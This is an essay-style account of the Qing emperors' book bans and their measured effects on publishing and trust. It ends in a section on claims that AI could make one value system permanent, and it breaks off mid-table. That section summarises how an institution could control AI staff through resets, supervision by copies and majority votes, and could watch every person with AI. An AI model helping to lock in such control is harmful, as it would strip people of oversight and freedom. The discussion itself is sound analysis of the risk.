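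### The dictionary of Wang Xihou

A few months after the emperor held Haicheng up as an example, a quarrel between two other men ruined him. Wang Xihou, a provincial degree-holder in Jiangxi, had published a dictionary, the *Ziguan*, in 1775. The standard dictionary, commissioned by Kangxi, was enormous and hard to search, so Wang grouped related words together to make his easier to use. In 1777 Wang Longnan, who bore him a grudge, reported that Wang Xihou had dared to criticise Kangxi's dictionary in his preface.

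Haicheng thought this presumptuous and proposed taking away the author's degree. The emperor then looked at the book himself. In the notes at the front, Wang Xihou had printed the personal names of Confucius, Kangxi, Yongzheng and Qianlong in full. Subjects were supposed to avoid these characters or leave out a stroke. Under questioning, Wang explained that he had listed them to teach young students which ones to avoid. He said he had later realised his mistake and recarved the page.

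The emperor called Wang's use of forbidden names an unheard-of act of treason, although the law code's normal penalty for accidentally writing one was a beating. The government executed Wang, confiscated his property and condemned his closest relatives. Haicheng had sent more banned books to Beijing than any other governor, but he had missed the offence in the opening pages of Wang's book. The emperor dismissed him and had him sentenced to death, though he was spared.

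Wang could not have known from the campaign's published aims that he was in danger. He was not a Ming loyalist and did not mention barbarians. He died for a different crime from the one the informer reported, and a governor with years of practice had read the book and judged it a minor matter. Other governors could only conclude that it was safer to propose too heavy a penalty and let the emperor reduce it, as he had for Qu Dajun's relatives.

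Editors could offend by removing words as well as by leaving insults in. In the same year, the emperor rebuked scholars in the capital for replacing the characters for *yi* and *di* when they copied the works of Zong Ze, a general who had fought the Jurchens in the 1120s, and of the Ming official Yang Jisheng. *Textual Avoidance of the Taboo Terms Hulu and Yidi in the Qing Dynasty*, a comparison of surviving editions, traces the rebuke to Yongzheng's complaint in 1733 that people who printed blanks or other characters in place of such words were implying that the Manchus were the barbarians in question.

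Censorship of the Complete Library continued after it was finished. In 1787 the emperor noticed that Li Qing, a historian whose work was in it, had listed resemblances between the first Qing emperor to rule from Beijing and the last Ming emperor. He ordered a new review, and the editors withdrew eleven works that their colleagues had approved.

### Counting the banned books

The bibliographer Chen Naiqian's 1932 index lists 2,453 titles for complete destruction and 402 for partial destruction, or 2,855 altogether. Adding its separate lists of fifty sets of printing blocks and twenty-four stone inscriptions gives 2,929. Liguan Wang, following the historian R. Kent Guy, gives similar figures of more than 2,400 banned titles and another 400 to 500 that needed revision. Bai and colleagues combine official lists with later research and arrive at 3,102.

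The figures differ mainly because the government never produced one complete list. The provinces and the ministries in Beijing compiled their own lists, and officials kept adding titles after the editors had finished the first copy of the Complete Library in 1781. Many reports have also been lost, and Guy thought that only a third to a half of the original documents from 1774 to 1776 survive. A book could appear under two titles, and a ban on all of an author's works might count as one entry or twenty.

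Scholars also disagree about what counts as banned. Schneider regards the usual figure of nearly 3,000 as the number of books that people handed in for examination, some of which the censors may have burned only in part or not at all. These figures are for titles. The historian Huang Aiping put the number of copies destroyed at over 150,000, along with over 80,000 printing blocks.

### What the emperor intended

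L. Carrington Goodrich's *The Literary Inquisition of Ch'ien-Lung* (1935), the first full study in English, treated the campaign as the emperor's own project. It argued that he set out to remove every slight to the Manchus from Chinese literature and used the search for rare books to do so. Guy disagreed in *The Emperor's Four Treasuries* (1987), arguing that the campaign grew out of the dealings between the emperor, ambitious officials and scholars with their own quarrels, and that nobody had planned its full extent in 1772. In his reading, the edict of 1774 began a separate operation that used the existing book-collecting network.

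The sequence of events supports Guy's account. The emperor's first complaint was about the quality of the books he was getting, the double payments were Haicheng's idea, and the competition for posts was Sanbao's. But the secret instructions to Jiangsu and Zhejiang suggest that the emperor wanted offensive books removed at least a year before he said so publicly, while he was still promising owners tolerance. He may have sincerely meant to tolerate the owners but never the books, and until 1777 he mostly kept to that distinction.

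Liguan Wang accepts that the operation was new but thinks it was meant to replace prosecutions with the quiet destruction of books. That fits the treatment of Qu Dajun's family but fits less well with what followed, because a search this thorough was bound to find living writers.

Okamoto calculates that more than ninety percent of the books on the banned lists date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and they include works on geography, military technology and the outside world. She concludes that the Qing also wanted to break up the networks through which Chinese scholars exchanged information. Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation, since a late Ming book on frontier defence would almost inevitably have described the Jurchens as an enemy. Schneider reads the condemned passages one by one and in some cases still can't see what the censors objected to.

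### Self-censorship

The historian Wang Fansen's *Capillary Function of Power* (2013) is about people the government never contacted. Gu Songjie, in a review of the book, explains Wang's thesis that the inquisitions created enough pressure for authors, editors and collectors to delete sensitive passages and hide books on their own initiative. The title, which comes from an image of the philosopher Michel Foucault's, likens the way the state's power reached these people to the way blood reaches the body's smallest vessels.

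Several studies of individual books support him. Guo Mingfang (2024), in *《省軒考古類編》版本考*, traces a reference work on government institutions that a Hangzhou publisher printed around 1726, which listed Lü Liuliang among those who had checked the text. After the Zeng Jing case, someone gouged his name out of the printing block, leaving a gap in later copies. In 1758 another firm carved new blocks and closed the gap, so readers of that edition could not tell that Lü had been involved.

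Wang Yong'an did the same to his own work. He had compiled a history of his village near Shanghai, which probably had only a handful of readers, praising local families for their loyalty to the Ming. Xu Weiheng (2024), in *清代前期蘇松地方社會的政治情境與鄉鎮志書寫*, compares two versions of the history and finds that late in Yongzheng's reign Wang cut passages that expressed nostalgia for the Ming or treated the southern courts as legitimate.

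Okamoto gives other examples. In later printings of the works of Sun Chengzong, a Ming commander, the name of one of his disciples is illegible. A revised edition of a book by another commander omits the word "brigand" where it referred to the Manchus. Some scholars burned their riskier papers and published the rest under titles such as *Remnants from the Burning*, which let readers know that some papers had been destroyed. Zhou Lianggong, who had served both dynasties, wrote one of his books in a Qing prison in 1659. Luo Qin's *《因樹屋書影》版本流變考* traces the changes that private individuals and officials made to its text over the next century.

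The harshness of the law could explain all this even though prosecutions were rare. Bai and colleagues put the number of inquisition cases under Qianlong at about a hundred, over sixty years and in a population that passed 200 million. An owner's chance of being prosecuted was tiny. But the penalty could be the death of his whole family, and a printer could cut out a name with a chisel in a few minutes, so there was reason to do it even if discovery seemed unlikely. The officials' unpredictability made people more cautious, because someone who doesn't know where the limit is must stay well away from it.

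Peng Chuanhu, the son of a retired official, told interrogators in 1757 that he had burned even his copy of the novel *Water Margin* in the stove because the government had banned it. He evidently knew about the ban, which was only three years old. But he was being interrogated about forbidden histories and had every reason to claim that he had burned his books, so his statement is weak evidence that he did.

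Gu's summary credits the inquisitions with thorough control over what individuals thought, which is more than these examples show. A printer who chiseled out Lü's name still knew whose name it was. Wang Fansen groups deleting with hiding, but they affect the next generation differently, because a hidden book can be brought out again, while a deleted passage is lost unless another copy survives.

### Enforcement in the book trade

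The Qing had no office that read books before publication. A printer could carve and sell whatever he liked, and trouble came only if someone complained. Timothy Brook, a historian of the Ming and Qing book trade, therefore doubts that "state censorship" is the right term. In *The Chinese state in Ming society*, he accepts that emperors banned books and writers, but thinks modern historians have imagined something like the near-total controls of twentieth-century Chinese governments. He thinks they should look instead at what happened each time someone brought a book, or more often a writer, to an emperor's attention. The cases of Zhuang, Dai, Zeng and Wang Xihou all began with one person who had a reason to complain. In two of them, local officials had already seen the book and either let it pass or proposed a mild penalty.

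The best evidence for patchy enforcement comes from Sibao, a group of villages in the mountains of western Fujian whose families printed cheap books for much of southern China. The county seat was nearly a day's journey away by a single mountain road. Liguan Wang checked the stock lists of Sibao publishers against the bans. The Xiangshan Tang firm owned printing blocks for 77 titles, of which 12 were forbidden. A member of the same family founded Zaizi Tang around the end of the eighteenth century. Of its 103 titles, 13 were forbidden, including three histories of the Ming. The founder's grandfather had not inherited any blocks, so the firm had probably carved the blocks for these titles after the great campaign.

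Some of these were romances or popular novels like *The Western Chamber*, which the government banned for corrupting morals. Selling them was less dangerous than selling a loyalist history. A list of printing blocks from a family's division of property also doesn't prove that the family kept printing from them. Liguan Wang suggests that Sibao printed offensive books partly to sell them to the book bureaus at double the price. The peddler Xu Jingguo's dealings make this plausible, but no record connects a Sibao printer with a bureau.

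Qianlong's government also restricted what families could put in their genealogies. Zheng Xiaochun (2016), in *清乾隆朝谱禁与徽州宗谱之重修实践*, finds that enforcement of these rules also varied, and was stricter in some places than in others. The rules changed how families in Huizhou, a merchant region of Anhui, compiled their genealogies for a while, but the policy was short-lived, and Zheng considers its practical effect limited.

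Brook and Wang Fansen are partly describing different people. A scholar or publisher in a city like Suzhou had good reason to cut his own text, because he had rivals, neighbours who could read, and candidates for office competing to find banned books. In the villages of Sibao, a few related families controlled the trade, so an informer would have had to denounce his own relatives.

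## Effects of the Qing bans on books, trust and schooling since 1773

Patchy enforcement can still do a lot of harm if it frightens people whom no official ever visits. Two groups of economists have tried to measure that harm. Bai, Jia and Yang counted the books that Chinese publishers issued before and after the Complete Library campaign, and found damage that lasted about seventy years. Melanie Meng Xue and Mark Koyama studied the prefectures where the government had prosecuted someone for writing. They counted the charities there, then measured literacy and trust among modern residents, and found damage that is still visible.

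Neither study seems to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates papers for comment without peer review, issued Bai's paper in December 2024, and UC San Diego, where Jia works, calls it a discussion paper. Xue and Koyama's paper has gone through several drafts since 2016, and Xue (2026) still lists a 2021 version as a working paper in her CV.

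### Comparing banned subjects with safe ones

A simple count of titles can't show what the ban did, because Chinese publishing also responded to population growth, civil wars and new technology. Bai and colleagues therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same years. Suppose that before a ban publishers issued 100 titles a year on military strategy and 100 on medicine, and that afterwards they issued 90 on strategy and 110 on medicine. If strategy would otherwise have grown as medicine did, the effect of the ban is

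(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20

The number of strategy titles fell by only ten, but it was twenty lower than it would have been without the ban. Anything that affects both subjects equally, such as a war that closes half the printing shops, cancels out in the comparison.

The comparison covers 161,007 titles from 1662 to 1949, in the fifty subject categories that Chinese librarians had used for centuries. Each category's censorship score is the percentage of titles banned among those that the editors of the Complete Library either banned or approved. The average score was 12 percent and the highest 62 percent. Chronicle history, imperial decrees and memorials, military strategy, and various religions scored highest, while medicine and the study of an ancient glossary called the *Erya* were among the lowest.

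Bai and colleagues counted only the bans imposed for a book's content, which were 72 percent of the total. The rest covered everything a disgraced author had written, whatever the subject. The researchers also left out 272 lost books because their subjects are no longer known.

Before the ban, from the 1660s to 1772, the heavily and lightly banned categories followed similar paths, as the method requires.

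### A fall until the 1830s and an uneven recovery

The two groups of categories diverged soon after 1773. Bai and colleagues report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in censorship. The standard deviation measures the typical spread between categories and is 16 percentage points here, so a category in which officials had banned 28 percent of the titles is one standard deviation above the average of 12 percent. Each such increase was associated with 15 or 18 percent fewer titles a year between 1773 and 1839, depending on the statistical model. Both percentages are approximated from logarithms, and the 18 percent is closer to 17 when converted exactly.

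The table converts their main estimates in the same way. Two asterisks mark figures that would be unlikely to arise by chance (the usual 5 percent standard), and one marks figures that meet only a looser 10 percent standard. Figures without an asterisk are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Change for each standard deviation of censorship | 1773–1839 | 1840–1911 | 1912–1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
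| All titles | −17%** | −8% | +19% |
| First printings | −21%** | −5% | +9% |
| Reprints | +3% | −3% | +21% |
| Titles from state publishers | −42%** | −45%** | −20% |
| Variety of words typical of banned titles | −21%** | −16%* | −4% |
| Chance that a treaty port published in the category | −13%** | −6% | −2% |
| The same chance in other prefectures | −13%** | −25%* | 0% |

Almost all of the decline in publishing was in new works, because publishers kept reprinting old ones at about the same rate. A scholar in 1800 could therefore buy much of the older literature on a sensitive subject, but fewer people were adding to it.

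Publishers kept avoiding these subjects for about fifty years after the government stopped executing people over them; the last literary inquisition in Xue and Koyama's data dates from 1788. The Qianlong Emperor therefore did better on the fourth measure of success, whether an effect outlives enforcement, than Li Si, whose ban seems to have lost its effect within a generation.

The extent of the recovery after 1840 is uncertain. The best estimate for 1840 to 1911 is still a shortfall of 8 percent, and the usual margin of error runs from a shortfall of 26 percent to a surplus of 15 percent, which is consistent with anything from almost no recovery to a full one. Bai and colleagues' estimates for each five-year period are better evidence, and they show the gap shrinking considerably after the 1840s.

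They connect the timing with the decline of the Qing state. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–1842 and forced it to open treaty ports, where foreigners had their own legal jurisdiction. From 1851 to 1864 the government fought the Taiping Rebellion, a devastating civil war. Publishers in the treaty ports returned to the censored subjects first. Elsewhere the shortfall seems to have roughly doubled after 1840, and in inland prefectures, away from the coast and the Yangtze River, it grew from 16 to 31 percent. Both post-1840 figures are imprecise, but they are hard to reconcile with a national revival before 1911. The regional results also rely on the half of the titles whose publisher is known.

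State publishers cut their output in censored subjects by more than two-fifths and kept it at that lower level until the dynasty fell, longer than other publishers did, as one would expect of government offices. They produced only about 6 percent of all titles, so private publishers account for most of the overall pattern.

The range of forbidden words in book titles also recovered late. Bai and colleagues extracted 1,714 distinct keywords from the banned titles, such as "Imperial Ming" and "Chronicle". Books on the old subjects came back after 1840, but their titles used a narrower range of these keywords until 1911. The estimate is borderline, and the narrower range may only mean that publishers chose titles cautiously.

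### Fear and lost books

A ban can reduce writing by frightening writers and publishers or by destroying books that later writers would have needed. Writers and publishers may recover from the fear once the threat is gone, but historians can't use sources that have burned.

Of the 3,102 banned titles, 1,783 survive and 1,319 are lost. To find out which mechanism mattered more, Bai and colleagues scored each category separately on its surviving and its lost banned books. If missing sources had been the main problem, the categories that lost the most books should have stayed depressed. The number of keywords did fall somewhat further in those categories, by 24 percent against 20 percent on the score for surviving books, but after 1840 the remaining shortfall was 8 or 9 percent on either score and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

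This test is weaker than it looks because it measures permanent loss better than access at the time. A book counts as surviving if a modern cataloguer found even one copy, which a family may have kept in a chest until 1900. For a reader in 1800, a book hidden in another province was as unavailable as a burned one. The two scores may therefore describe nearly the same experience for that reader.

There is also no estimate of how many of the 1,319 lost titles would have disappeared without the campaign. Many Ming books printed in small runs would have been lost anyway, so the campaign did not cause all of the losses. Officials reported destroying tens of thousands of books, yet more than half of the banned titles survived.

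The decline in harmless books is better evidence of fear. Bai and colleagues used software that represents words as lists of numbers, with similarly used words close together, to score whether each title resembled the banned books or the approved ones. For each standard deviation of censorship, the number of titles resembling the banned books fell by 21 percent, and the number of other titles fell by 18 percent. Since these other titles made up about 85 percent of the total, most of the missing books were ones the government had no obvious reason to ban.

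A title is a poor guide to a book's contents, though. The emperor executed Wang Xihou for a dictionary with a harmless title, and some of the unprinted books with harmless titles may also have had risky passages. Even so, the fall in books with such titles is hard to explain by missing sources, and it matches the chiselled-out names and cut passages that Wang Fansen and others have found in individual works.

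### Publishers who left and writers who never wrote

Bai and colleagues find that the number of publishers working in a category fell by about a fifth for each standard-deviation increase in censorship. Once they account for the number of publishers, censorship has no further detectable effect on the number of books. Few firms lasted long enough to change their lists in response to the ban and later change them back. Publishers left the censored subjects between 1773 and 1839, and new ones entered after 1840.

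It was cheap to start printing in Qing China because a publisher needed only carved wooden blocks, not a stock of metal type. Many publishers were private individuals who printed their own work for friends. Over sixty-seven years, nearly all publishers would have died or closed anyway, so the ban probably worked mainly by discouraging their successors.

A subject with fewer books will always have fewer publishers, whichever decline came first. To get around this problem, Bai and colleagues predicted the number of publishers in each category from the number of new publishers in the whole country and the category's earlier share of books. Their prediction worked and their result held. But the share they used for the years after 1840 came from the end of the previous period, when the ban had already reduced it, so the predicted number isn't fully independent of censorship.

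They also tried to separate publishers' choices from authors' choices, using the life dates of 5,805 writers. An author who died before the campaign can't have censored himself in response to it, so any later fall in the printing of his work must reflect choices by publishers or heirs. Between 1773 and 1839, publishers printed about 17 percent fewer such works in censored subjects for each standard deviation, and after 1840 the gap closed.

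The gap in publications did not close for authors who had lived under the ban. Publishers after 1840 had much less to fear, but they issued about 41 percent fewer of these authors' books for each additional standard deviation of censorship. Presumably many of the books did not exist because their authors had chosen other subjects or burned their drafts. This is only a correlation across fifty categories, but if it holds, the revival of publishing in the 1840s did not replace what two generations had left unwritten.

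### Problems with counting surviving books

The catalogue behind all these figures leaves out books that did not survive, so if frightened owners burned risky books, the fall in publishing will look larger than it was. Besides checking for missing editions, Bai and colleagues point out that publication in the censored categories later revived. This is weak evidence against the bias, because books printed after 1840 faced fewer searches and would have been more likely to survive.

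The catalogue is also biased in the other direction, because the campaign destroyed books printed before 1773. It understates how many titles on the censored subjects appeared before the ban, so it makes the fall look too small. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Another problem is that the censorship score also reflects official approval. The least censored categories were the ones whose books the emperor had collected, catalogued and praised, and scholars of the late eighteenth century were already enthusiastic about the close study of ancient texts. Some of the gap between chronicle history and the classics may therefore have come from growth in the classics. The Han government had shifted learning considerably through sponsorship, without banning anything.

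Bai and colleagues also note that they can't fully separate supply from demand. Publishers may have stopped offering histories of the Ming because they were afraid, because customers no longer wanted them, or because customers were afraid to be seen buying them. Fear in either group would be an effect of the ban, but a change in taste would have happened without it.

They suggest, more speculatively, that the suppression contributed to China's intellectual stagnation between the 1770s and 1830s, while Europe was industrialising. The reformer Liang Qichao, who helped revive forbidden books, made a similar argument in 1921. But only about 11 percent of Chinese titles concerned the natural sciences, and the estimates for those are too noisy to support a strong conclusion. The lost books were mostly about history and politics, so the more direct harm was probably to the country's understanding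 of its own government.

### Charities, trust and literacy

Most prosecutions for writing began when one person denounced another, so they could damage relations between neighbours as well as the supply of books. Xue and Koyama (2019) test this in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, using 86 cases from the imperial archives. They use "social capital" to mean the attitudes and norms that help people cooperate.

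The method is again difference-in-differences, this time comparing places instead of subjects. For each decade from 1700 to 1830, Xue and Koyama compare prefectures that had already had a case with those that had not. The comparison is more convincing if the timing of cases was partly luck, and they argue that it was, because it depended on the emperors' whims. One man was punished for a verse in which a clear wind that cannot read turns the pages of his book, because the character for "clear" is also the name of the Qing. Another wrote about a clear wind and a bright moon, and "bright" is the character for Ming. The emperor spared him at the last moment because poets use these phrases all the time.

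Xue and Koyama's main result is that the number of small local charities fell after a prefecture's first case, by 38 percent on average relative to the comparison prefectures. These charities fed the poor, supported widows and orphans and paid for burials. The gap widened for four decades and remained when the records end in the early twentieth century. Xue and Koyama also find that fewer prominent people came from a prefecture after a case, especially among those who came of age in the same decade. An earlier paper, *The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue 2015), found that fewer men sat the provincial and prefectural examinations.

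Charities are a good measure because the government did not object to them. A scholar who stopped founding soup kitchens was avoiding a legal activity, perhaps because it meant holding meetings and attracting attention. According to Xue and Koyama (2018), an earlier draft, the records don't track closures, so the whole difference comes from fewer charities being founded.

For the twentieth century Xue and Koyama use other evidence:

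1. In the Chinese General Social Survey, people in prefectures with a history of literary inquisitions have less trust in others in general. The 2018 draft adds that their trust in family members is no lower.
2. People born there early in the twentieth century were five percentage points less likely to be literate, according to the 1982 census. Only about 15 percent of people could read at that time, so this is a large gap.
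3. People there take less interest in politics and less part in running their communities. VoxDev's *Institutions & Political Economy* page gives the same conclusion in its summary of an article Xue wrote in 2022.

In the early twentieth century, villages paid for and ran their own primary schools, so a village whose people did not cooperate would have had a worse school or none. The government centralised schooling in the 1930s, and the literacy gap became much smaller for children educated between then and the 1960s. It reappeared among those who went to school during the Cultural Revolution, when schooling again depended on local initiative. The gap was also largest in the countryside. An old difference in wealth or talent would not obviously shrink and return in this way, so the pattern supports the idea that the gap came from a lack of cooperation.

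### Doubts about effects that last for centuries

The charity result is the most credible part of the study because it compares each prefecture with its own past, but cause and effect could still run the other way. Wang Xihou died because an enemy informed on him. If neighbours in a prefecture were coming to dislike one another, that would have produced both more informers and fewer charities. The method can't rule this out, because it removes only the differences between prefectures that stay constant.

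The modern results depend on comparing places at a single time, which is riskier. The economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies of this type from leading journals in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, crops, dialects and incomes, so a hundred prefectures may provide only as much independent information as a dozen. Standard tests treat them as a hundred independent observations and so greatly overstate the certainty of the results. Kelly replaced the historical variable in these studies with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. These patterns often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did.

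Xue and Koyama's paper had not appeared in a journal, so it wasn't among the 27, but the objection applies to their results on trust, literacy and political interest, and to their attempt to show causation. They use a prefecture's distances from the old Manchu capital in the northeast and from the nearest Manchu garrison, which they think affected the chance of a prosecution but nothing else that matters for trust. Distance from the northeast changes smoothly across the map, as do rainfall, rice farming and the strength of family lineages. The two distances give consistent answers in a statistical check, but they could also do so if they shared the same flaw.

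The Spanish Inquisition offers a comparison with far more cases. In *The Long-run Effects of Religious Persecution* (2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mauricio Drelichman, Jordi Vidal-Robert and Hans-Joachim Voth used records of over 67,000 trials between 1480 and 1820. They found that Spanish municipalities with more persecution are poorer today, with less education and less trust, even after allowing for how wealthy and religious they had been. The Chinese results are similar, which makes both somewhat more believable, since the two governments had different religions, laws and targets. But the Spanish study also compares places on a modern map, so it is open to Kelly's objection even though it passed peer review, as did all the studies he criticised.

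### Why books can return before trust

Both sets of findings concern the same government frightening the same educated class, yet they appear to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Bai and colleagues measure whether a subject recovered anywhere in China, which a few dozen new publishers in Shanghai could bring about, while Xue and Koyama measure whether a particular prefecture recovered. Bai and colleagues' figures for inland China, where the shortfall continued until 1911, are much closer to Xue and Koyama's findings than the national average is.

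Books and trust also recover differently. A single hidden copy is enough to bring back a text, and one publisher can profit from printing it without waiting for anyone else. A charity's founder needs neighbours who will give money and believe that he won't steal it. If each neighbour expects the others not to take part, it makes sense for each to stay out, even long after the original reason for doing so has gone. Xue and Koyama describe this as a switch to a new equilibrium. It resembles Kuran's village of silent dissenters, except that the charity's neighbours have no hidden enthusiasm that a bold person could release.

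A reader in Hunan could also buy a Shanghai edition of a history that nobody in Hunan had dared to print, but trust between neighbours had to develop locally.

This explanation is only needed if the modern trust gap is real. The case for a lasting effect on charities up to about 1900 is fairly good, but the case for an effect on people surveyed today is much weaker. The Taiping war, the fall of the empire, the Japanese invasion, the communist revolution and the Cultural Revolution all came between the last prosecutions and the modern surveys. Xue and Koyama check that several of these don't account for their results on literacy, but each of the events gave people in some places new reasons to distrust one another.

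### Forbidden histories before the revolution of 1911

Eyewitness accounts of the Manchu conquest were among the texts that returned. *Ten Days at Yangzhou*, a short memoir by a resident named Wang Xiuchu, describes how he hid with his family while Qing troops killed, raped and looted after capturing the city in May 1645. Another account describes the killings at Jiading that summer, after the townspeople resisted an order to wear their hair in the Manchu style. By the mid-nineteenth century, editors had included both in printed collections of writings on the fall of the Ming. In the 1880s an official named Yao Jinyuan printed the Qianlong Emperor's lists of banned books, which were by then a useful guide for collectors.

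Revolutionaries used the old accounts for political purposes. Liang Qichao recalled in *Intellectual Trends in the Qing Period* (1921) that in the late 1890s he and his colleagues at a school in Hunan secretly printed and circulated *Ten Days at Yangzhou* with their own comments. They did the same with a seventeenth-century attack on absolute monarchy by Huang Zongxi.

The writer Lu Xun, who studied in Japan in the following decade, remembered fellow students searching libraries in Tokyo and elsewhere for the writings of Ming loyalists and records of Manchu cruelty. They copied and printed these and sent them to China, hoping, he wrote in 1925, to revive old hatreds that people had forgotten. If he was right that people had forgotten, the emperors had achieved a good deal, because anger at the Manchus had faded in much of the country even though the texts had survived for two and a half centuries.

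In 1903 Zou Rong, an eighteen-year-old student, published *The Revolutionary Army*, a pamphlet that called for the overthrow of the Manchus. He wrote that he had wept before he could finish reading the accounts of Yangzhou and Jiading. Zhang Binglin, a classical scholar who wrote a preface for the pamphlet, printed the reigning emperor's personal name in a Shanghai newspaper and called him a clown. The Qianlong Emperor had executed Wang Xihou for a lesser offense.

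The Qing government wanted both men handed over, but they were in Shanghai's International Settlement, which foreigners governed, and the authorities there refused. A Settlement court sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and Zou to two. Zou died in his cell in 1905, shortly before he was due for release. His pamphlet continued to sell under various titles.

It is difficult to say how much the old books contributed to the revolution that ended the dynasty, because military defeats, failed reforms and a quarrel over railways gave people many new reasons to oppose it. Lu Xun thought the reprinted histories and everything else the students wrote had less influence than Zou's plain, direct pamphlet. He was relying on memory, but he had read both kinds of writing at the time, as one of the people they were meant to persuade.

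## The argument that AI could make ideological control permanent

The Qing court could not take custody of Zou Rong because foreigners governed the part of Shanghai where he lived. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that outsiders help end repressive governments sooner, and that one with no outsiders left might last for a very long time. Other writers have since applied this idea to AI.

### Caplan on succession

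Caplan was writing about totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives. In highlights from his argument that the economics website Econlib (2005) published in advance, he points out that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these endings were accidents. If they were accidents, later rulers could learn to avoid them.

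Caplan thinks a strict regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because its new leaders must be as committed as the old ones. While freer countries exist, though, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad demoralises them. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to see. His finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), appeared in a book on global catastrophes. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate, which he calls guesswork, of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

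Tokugawa Japan partly fits this account. It limited its contact with Europeans to a few Dutch traders and fell behind in weapons, as Caplan would expect, but more than two hundred years passed before foreign warships made the gap matter.

### MacAskill and the Hundred Schools

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Chinese history to discuss AI and value lock-in, which he defines as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). He compares the whole world today to China's Hundred Schools period, before the Qin conquest, when rival thinkers competed for rulers' attention. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he likens Chinese philosophy in that period to molten glass, which could still take many shapes, and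 says that by the Song dynasty it had cooled and set. He argues that writing let ideas influence society for thousands of years and that AI could extend that to millions.

A Happier World, a video channel, recounts in a script based on the book that the Qin took strong measures against rival schools and collapsed after fifteen years, and that every later dynasty until 1912 embraced Confucianism. However, the Han took at least two centuries to build a Confucian state, and the official canon kept growing afterwards. China's rulers preserved a set of texts for two thousand years, but they had much less control over how readers interpreted them.

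### What lock-in and singleton mean

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the most detailed version of the argument in 2022, and Forethought, a research organisation, released it as *AGI and Lock-in* in 2023. They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction would count as lock-in by this definition.

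The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying who cannot change them. A dictator who could relax an orthodoxy tomorrow, but never will, has locked it in for everyone else. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a tyrant's whim from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to argument.

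A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single top-level decision-maker for the world that no rival can challenge. It could be a dictator, an AI system or an elected world government. A singleton does not have to produce lock-in, because a world parliament might change its mind every year, and extinction would be lock-in without a singleton. The two are linked because a singleton has no rivals, and rivals were one of the main things that forced past governments to change.

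### How the argument works

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let someone build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not require AI that is cleverer than people.

The institution would first need an exact record of those values. A text is a poor record because nobody can ask Confucius whether he really approved of kings who gave up their thrones. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead, which could be a digital copy of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had discussed the founders' views with them at length, including difficult cases. When a new question came up, officials could restart the stored mind in its original state and ask it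 for a ruling.

Digital copies also need not decay as the hidden Christians' Latin prayers did when each generation learned the last one's mistakes. A computer can keep several copies of a file and correct each digit to match the majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of a wrong digit in a given place, an error remains with three copies only if at least two are wrong there, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents, where only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

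The second requirement is a loyal staff. Japanese priests signed false certificates and Zhejiang officials took bribes to ignore the Zhuang family's history, but AI systems that shared the institution's goals would have no reason to do either. Making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant ruler would face an easier version of the problem, because he could use AI no smarter than a person, spend heavily on testing it, and forbid faster but less reliable competitors.

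An AI that goes on learning might still come to want something else. The institution could guard against this in several ways:

1. It could often reset each system to an earlier state that it had tested.
2. Copies that had learned less could supervise copies that had learned more.
3. Many copies with slightly different experiences could decide the same question and take a majority vote.
4. It could keep its systems away from any argument or fact that seemed to unsettle them.

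Taken to the extreme, the fourth method would mean stopping all progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology. Li Si forbade scholars to use the past to criticize the present, whereas a government using this method would first censor what its own officials read.

The last requirement is power that nobody can overthrow. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic superiority, whose AI staff do all the essential work. Strikes could not hurt it, and it could afford to assign one AI system to watch every person. They estimate that renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, if suitable software had existed. They add that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If this continued,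 the yearly cost would be between $300 and $15,000 after ten years.

They are confident about the memory and the power but less confident about the staff, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They claim this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers jointly created such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, but they say little about whether it will happen.

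### Why governments have changed before

Finnveden and colleagues name four causes of past governments' instability and ask whether each would continue. They are responding to the natural assumption that if all past governments changed or fell, future ones will too.

Foreign intervention includes conquest, as when the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire, and subtler pressure, as when Soviet party members lost faith after seeing that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Leaders age and die, and successors with other views replace them. Technological or social change can favour new values, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. Internal rebellion succeeds when soldiers and police join it or let it happen, or when the rebels are strong enough to win without them.

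The table sets these causes beside what weakened control in China and Japan.

| What weakened control | In the three cases | Closest cause | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
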